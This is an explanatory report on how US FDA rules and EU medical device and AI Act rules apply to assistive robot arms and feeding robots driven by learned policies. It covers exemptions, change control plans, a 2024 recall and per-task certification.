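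FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Jaco* (2024) lists Kinova's arm under product code IQZ, for powered external limb components. The rule behind that code, the Code of Federal Regulations' *External limb prosthetic component*, puts the device in class I and exempts it from the 510(k). (The "Class 1" in the title of the recall record belongs to a separate scale for recalls, on which 1 is the most serious.)

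| Device | Class | 510(k) | FDA quality-system rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco (powered external limb component) | I | Exempt, within limits | Only records and complaint files |
| Feeding robots such as Obi (daily activity assist device) | I | Exempt, within limits | Mostly exempt unless sold as sterile |
| Prosthetic arms of the DEKA type, with several joints powered at once | II | Required | Apply in full |

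The rule for prosthesis parts, such as elbows and hooks, is an awkward fit for the Jaco, which is bolted to a wheelchair. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Medicine Therapeutic Devices* puts feeding robots in the same category as adapted utensils. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026), a study run by Obi's maker, reports no adverse events during one-week trials with 15 users. An exempt device can go on sale with less evidence than that.

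The DEKA arm is a motorised prosthesis for people who have lost an arm. FDA's *Product Classification* requires a 510(k) for this type of device, and the special controls include software hazard analysis and simulated use under worst-case conditions. An assistive arm may have as many joints as the DEKA arm, and a learned policy can move it without a command for each movement. But the class II rule covers only arms that replace a missing limb, so a device's class depends more on how the categories are worded than on its risk.

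FDA (2022) reviewed a powered prosthetic hand with the IQZ code as a class II device, under the rule for skin electrodes. An assistive arm sold with electrode sleeves like those in Yang and colleagues' study might therefore need a 510(k) even if the arm alone doesn't.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA's design rules normally apply to class I devices that run on software. However, FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) makes an exception for devices whose own classification rule exempts them, as the IQZ rule does. So FDA's quality-system rules don't require the maker of an arm under the IQZ rule to plan, verify and document a software change as the maker of a DEKA-type arm must. Many makers will do so anyway, because they also sell in Europe.

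### Where the exemption ends

Section 890.9 of *Physical Medicine Devices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the limits on exemption. The maker of an exempt device must file a 510(k) if the device has a different intended use from others of its type, or if it works by a "different fundamental scientific technology". The rule's examples are a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade, and a test that finds a microbe by its DNA instead of by growing it. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices* (2001) traces such limits to a 1998 list of exemptions, which predates arms controlled by a VLA.

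The DNA example favours counting a learned policy as a different technology. Both tests may identify the same microbe, but FDA treats them as different because they reach the result in different ways. A person steers a joystick arm or writes a scripted arm's path, whereas a VLA computes its own movements from camera images. It can also fail in ways the older arms can't, such as smoothly fetching the wrong drink.

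The laser example, however, suggests that a learned policy is not new science. A laser and a blade act on the body by different physical means, whereas a policy drives the same motors and gripper as the joystick. Powered arms have contained software for years, and Obi already moves to the mouth by itself. If a new way of choosing a path counted as new science, makers would have to file for almost every improved algorithm.

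FDA doesn't appear to have published a decision on a VLA-driven assistive arm. A less quoted condition in section 890.9 may matter more, because it limits the exemption to devices with "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of products already sold in their type. Powered limb components that choose their own path to the user's face are hard to find. A maker has a fair case for staying exempt if the policy only fetches closed bottles to a table, but should file, or at least ask FDA, if the policy brings anything to the user's mouth. Delivering medicine could also count as a different intended use.

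Filing is a risk for the maker because the law puts the arm in class III if FDA finds no equivalent device on the market. FDA can agree to a lower class through De Novo, its route for new kinds of device.

### What a predetermined change control plan contains

A 510(k) covers a device as it was when FDA reviewed it. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists future software changes and their test methods. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without another submission. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a plan with three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in detail in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The robot arm examples below are illustrative.

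| Part | What FDA expects | Example for an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific, limited changes, how often they happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they go to every device or only some | Retrain the grasping policy for cups 6 to 9 cm wide, at most once a month, for all users |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, pass marks, release, monitoring and rollback | 93 runs with at most one failure, five runs of each old task, and a return to the old version after one near miss |
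| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together | A lighter grip and a faster carry may each be safe, but together could spill the drink |

The maker must follow the plan exactly. A change that the plan doesn't list, or that misses a pass mark, falls under FDA's ordinary rules and will usually need a new submission. Most changes to the plan itself will also need one. In the guidance's examples, a maker could retrain a patient monitor under a PCCP to give fewer false alarms, but could not add a new kind of prediction. For an arm, a plan might similarly cover better grasping of cups but not handing out tablets.

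FDA may also require labelling that tells users the device has such a plan and summarises each change when it arrives. A user who has learned where the arm stops a cup in front of their face needs to know before the next use if an update has changed that position.

### An exempt arm has no submission to attach a plan to

FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of a marketing submission, which can be a 510(k), a De Novo request or a premarket approval application. A maker that sells under the IQZ exemption files none of these, so FDA doesn't review its plan for future changes. As long as the arm stays within the limits in section 890.9, the maker can send a new control policy to every user without FDA review.

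This is convenient, but the maker must judge on its own, at every update, whether the arm is still exempt. If it judges wrongly, it sells a device without the clearance it needs. A company that files once and obtains a PCCP does more work at the start, but its regulatory position is much clearer afterwards. Exempt makers can still write the same three-part plan for themselves, and a hospital, insurer or disability organisation that buys arms can ask to see it.

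### Three updates under the US rules

Suppose a maker wants to release three changes. The first fixes a bug that stops the keep-out zones around the user's eyes from moving when the seat reclines. The second replaces the VLA for all users. The third has the arm in one home fine-tune its policy every night on that day's recordings.

| Update | Filed if the arm is exempt | Filed if the arm has a 510(k) and a PCCP | Tests to run | Records to keep |
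|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Nothing beforehand, but a report to FDA if the fix reduces a risk to health | The same | The zones in every seat position, then the old tasks | The fault, complaints about it, and which arms have the fix |
| New VLA for everyone | A 510(k) if the new model takes the arm past section 890.9 | A new 510(k), unless the plan covers this exact kind of change | Every task again, on each model of arm and in several homes | Model version, training data, results and the reason for filing or not filing |
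| Nightly fine-tuning | Nothing, if the arm stays within section 890.9 | Nothing, if the plan allows automatic local updates and each version passes | Old and new tasks before each version runs near the user | Every version, its data and its test results |

For the exempt arm, the tests are mostly good practice and not a legal duty.

The bug fix needs no PCCP. Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that a PCCP applies only to changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and a fix that only restores the cleared behaviour normally doesn't. But a repair to arms already in homes can count as a "correction", which the maker must report within ten working days if it reduces a risk to health. This duty applies to exempt devices too.

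Replacing the whole VLA is probably too large a change for a PCCP. The plan has to state which parts of the model may change, and a plan that allows "any better model" is neither specific nor limited. Retraining the same model on more cups fits a PCCP much better.

FDA's guidance allows automatic updates in a single home, but testing makes nightly ones impractical. Running each of ten old tasks five times, at two minutes a run, would take somebody 100 minutes a night. If each task succeeds 90% of the time, chance failures would also hold up more than half of the new versions, even if they were no worse than the old ones. Nightly updates in forty homes would produce 14,600 versions a year. A monthly update that a technician tests in the home is more realistic, and the arm can collect data between updates.

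### How Kinova handled a fault in installed arms

Jaco arms already in use were recalled in 2024 because a damaged arm could start a fire if it touched a wheelchair that leaked electricity. The recall covered 949 arms in four US states and a dozen other countries and territories, and FDA's record still lists it as open. FDA gave the cause as device design, although the arm's category is exempt from FDA's design rules. Following those rules might not have revealed the fault, which required both a damaged arm and a faulty wheelchair.

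Kinova left the arms with its customers and wrote to them in July 2024, asking them to contact the company for an assessment and read an updated user guide. It also told them to unplug the arm immediately if a damaged part of it touched the wheelchair. Many Jaco users can't pull out a plug, so a caregiver has to be there to do it. Distributors had to pass the warning to every user, confirm that each had understood it, keep a list of users and assess those who replied.

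A faulty policy would be easier to replace, because the maker could restore the previous version over the internet within hours. But the maker would need to know which version each arm was running, and if every arm were fine-tuned in its user's home, 949 arms could have 949 different policies. Withdrawing a policy also takes away the user's help with drinking, so the notice should list what still works, such as the joystick.

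Recalls usually start with complaints or reports, and there are few of those. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* shows 12 adverse event reports from 2022 to 2026 for all devices under product code IQZ, two involving fire. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. A policy that starts dropping one cup in ten after an update might never appear in these figures, so the maker has to monitor performance after updates.

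### Device class in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Fairman reports that Obi3 has a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law, as a class I device. An assistive arm that fetches and feeds would probably also be class I, because powered devices are class I unless a stricter rule applies. An arm sold for giving medicine might be in class IIa.

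In class I, the maker normally assesses its own device. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must be involved. Even a class I maker must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and evaluate clinical evidence. So although nobody outside the company approves the policy in a class I device, an EU inspector can ask for the tests behind it, which is stronger oversight than under the US exemption.

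Devices still sold under the EU's older directives can no longer be sold on that basis if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. EU guidance treats replacing a required user input with a closed-loop algorithm as a significant change, but generally not correcting an error. Replacing the joystick with a VLA looks like a clear case of a significant change. If a class I arm already meets the current regulation, the maker judges each change and updates its documentation. For higher classes, the notified body has to assess substantial changes.

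### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, human oversight and logging. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates and some definitions, and took effect on 27 July 2026. These are the dates that matter here:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI |
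| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

Users of an arm with a spoken assistant must therefore already be told that the voice is an AI, unless that is obvious. The high-risk rules will apply only if the AI is both the product itself or a safety component of it, and part of a product that needs a third-party assessment. A class I arm normally doesn't need this assessment, so it isn't high-risk however capable its policy is.

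For a class IIa arm, the definition of a safety component matters. The 2026 text covers components meant to prevent risks and components whose failure endangers people. Under the regulation's introduction, AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience has no "safety function", and a policy that fetches a cup could fit that description. But if the same policy can press a spoon against someone's teeth, its failure endangers a person, so it would still qualify as a safety component. A learned failure detector would qualify under either part of the definition.

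According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), if one unit of a product model is lawfully on sale before the deadline, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A maker could thus launch a class IIa arm in July 2028 and avoid those duties by leaving its control policy unchanged. This exception discourages improvements as well as careless updates.

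The AI Act has a similar provision to the PCCP. Changes that the provider specified in advance, at the first conformity assessment, don't count as substantial modifications and so don't require a new assessment. Like the PCCP, this helps only makers who go through an assessment.

| Update | Class I arm | Class IIa arm under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Test the zones and update the technical file; report a corrective action taken to prevent serious harm | The same, with a log of the fault |
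| New VLA for everyone | Repeat the risk assessment, tests and clinical evaluation, and check that the class still fits; no outside approval | Notified body assesses the change before release, probably including a new AI Act assessment |
| Nightly fine-tuning | Document the limits of the learning and keep every version; no outside approval | No new assessment if the first one covered these changes and each version stays within its limits |

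Makers still lack most of the technical standards for showing compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The way the Act applies to medical devices may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them to the part of the Act where most high-risk rules don't apply directly. Lawmakers did this for machinery in 2026, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that they kept medical devices under the full Act. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the pending revision of the Medical Device Regulation to settle the overlap between the two laws.

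### Arms sold as research or consumer products

Whether an arm is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. The US rules for limb components and daily activity aids both cover devices "intended for medical purposes". A company that sells a general-purpose arm to laboratories is outside these rules, even if a laboratory later uses the arm to feed someone. Advertising the arm as a way for paralysed people to eat would be evidence of a medical purpose.

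Hello Robot's Stretch 4 illustrates the limits of medical device rules, since the company doesn't yet sell it as an assistive product. When a family buys a research or consumer robot and installs a downloaded policy, no device maker is responsible for the combination. Nobody has to keep a file of complaints about the policy or trace the homes that use it. General product safety law still applies. In the EU, the machinery rules also apply, and they must include equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

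### Certifying one task at a time

A device class applies to the whole arm, even though fetching a bottle and holding a cup to someone's lips carry very different risks. Eide and Holt propose certifying each care task separately, in addition to CE marking. A robot must pass every critical requirement for a task, so excellent navigation can't make up for poor fall detection. In their worked example, moving a person from a bed to a wheelchair, the robot must stop when unexpected force exceeds 50 newtons and respond within 200 ms.

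The principle suits an assistive arm well, but the numbers need revising. The example allows no missed falls but requires only 15 simulated falls, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that 15 successes are compatible with a miss rate of about 19%. A limit of 50 newtons would also be far too high for a spoon at the mouth. The draft describes no robot that has gone through the process.

When evaluators can't agree on how well a robot meets a requirement, the proposal replaces certification on that point with operational controls such as human oversight. That is reasonable in a hospital, where a nurse can step in. If the user can't physically intervene and is home alone, the arm shouldn't do tasks that depend on that requirement until someone can measure how well it meets it.
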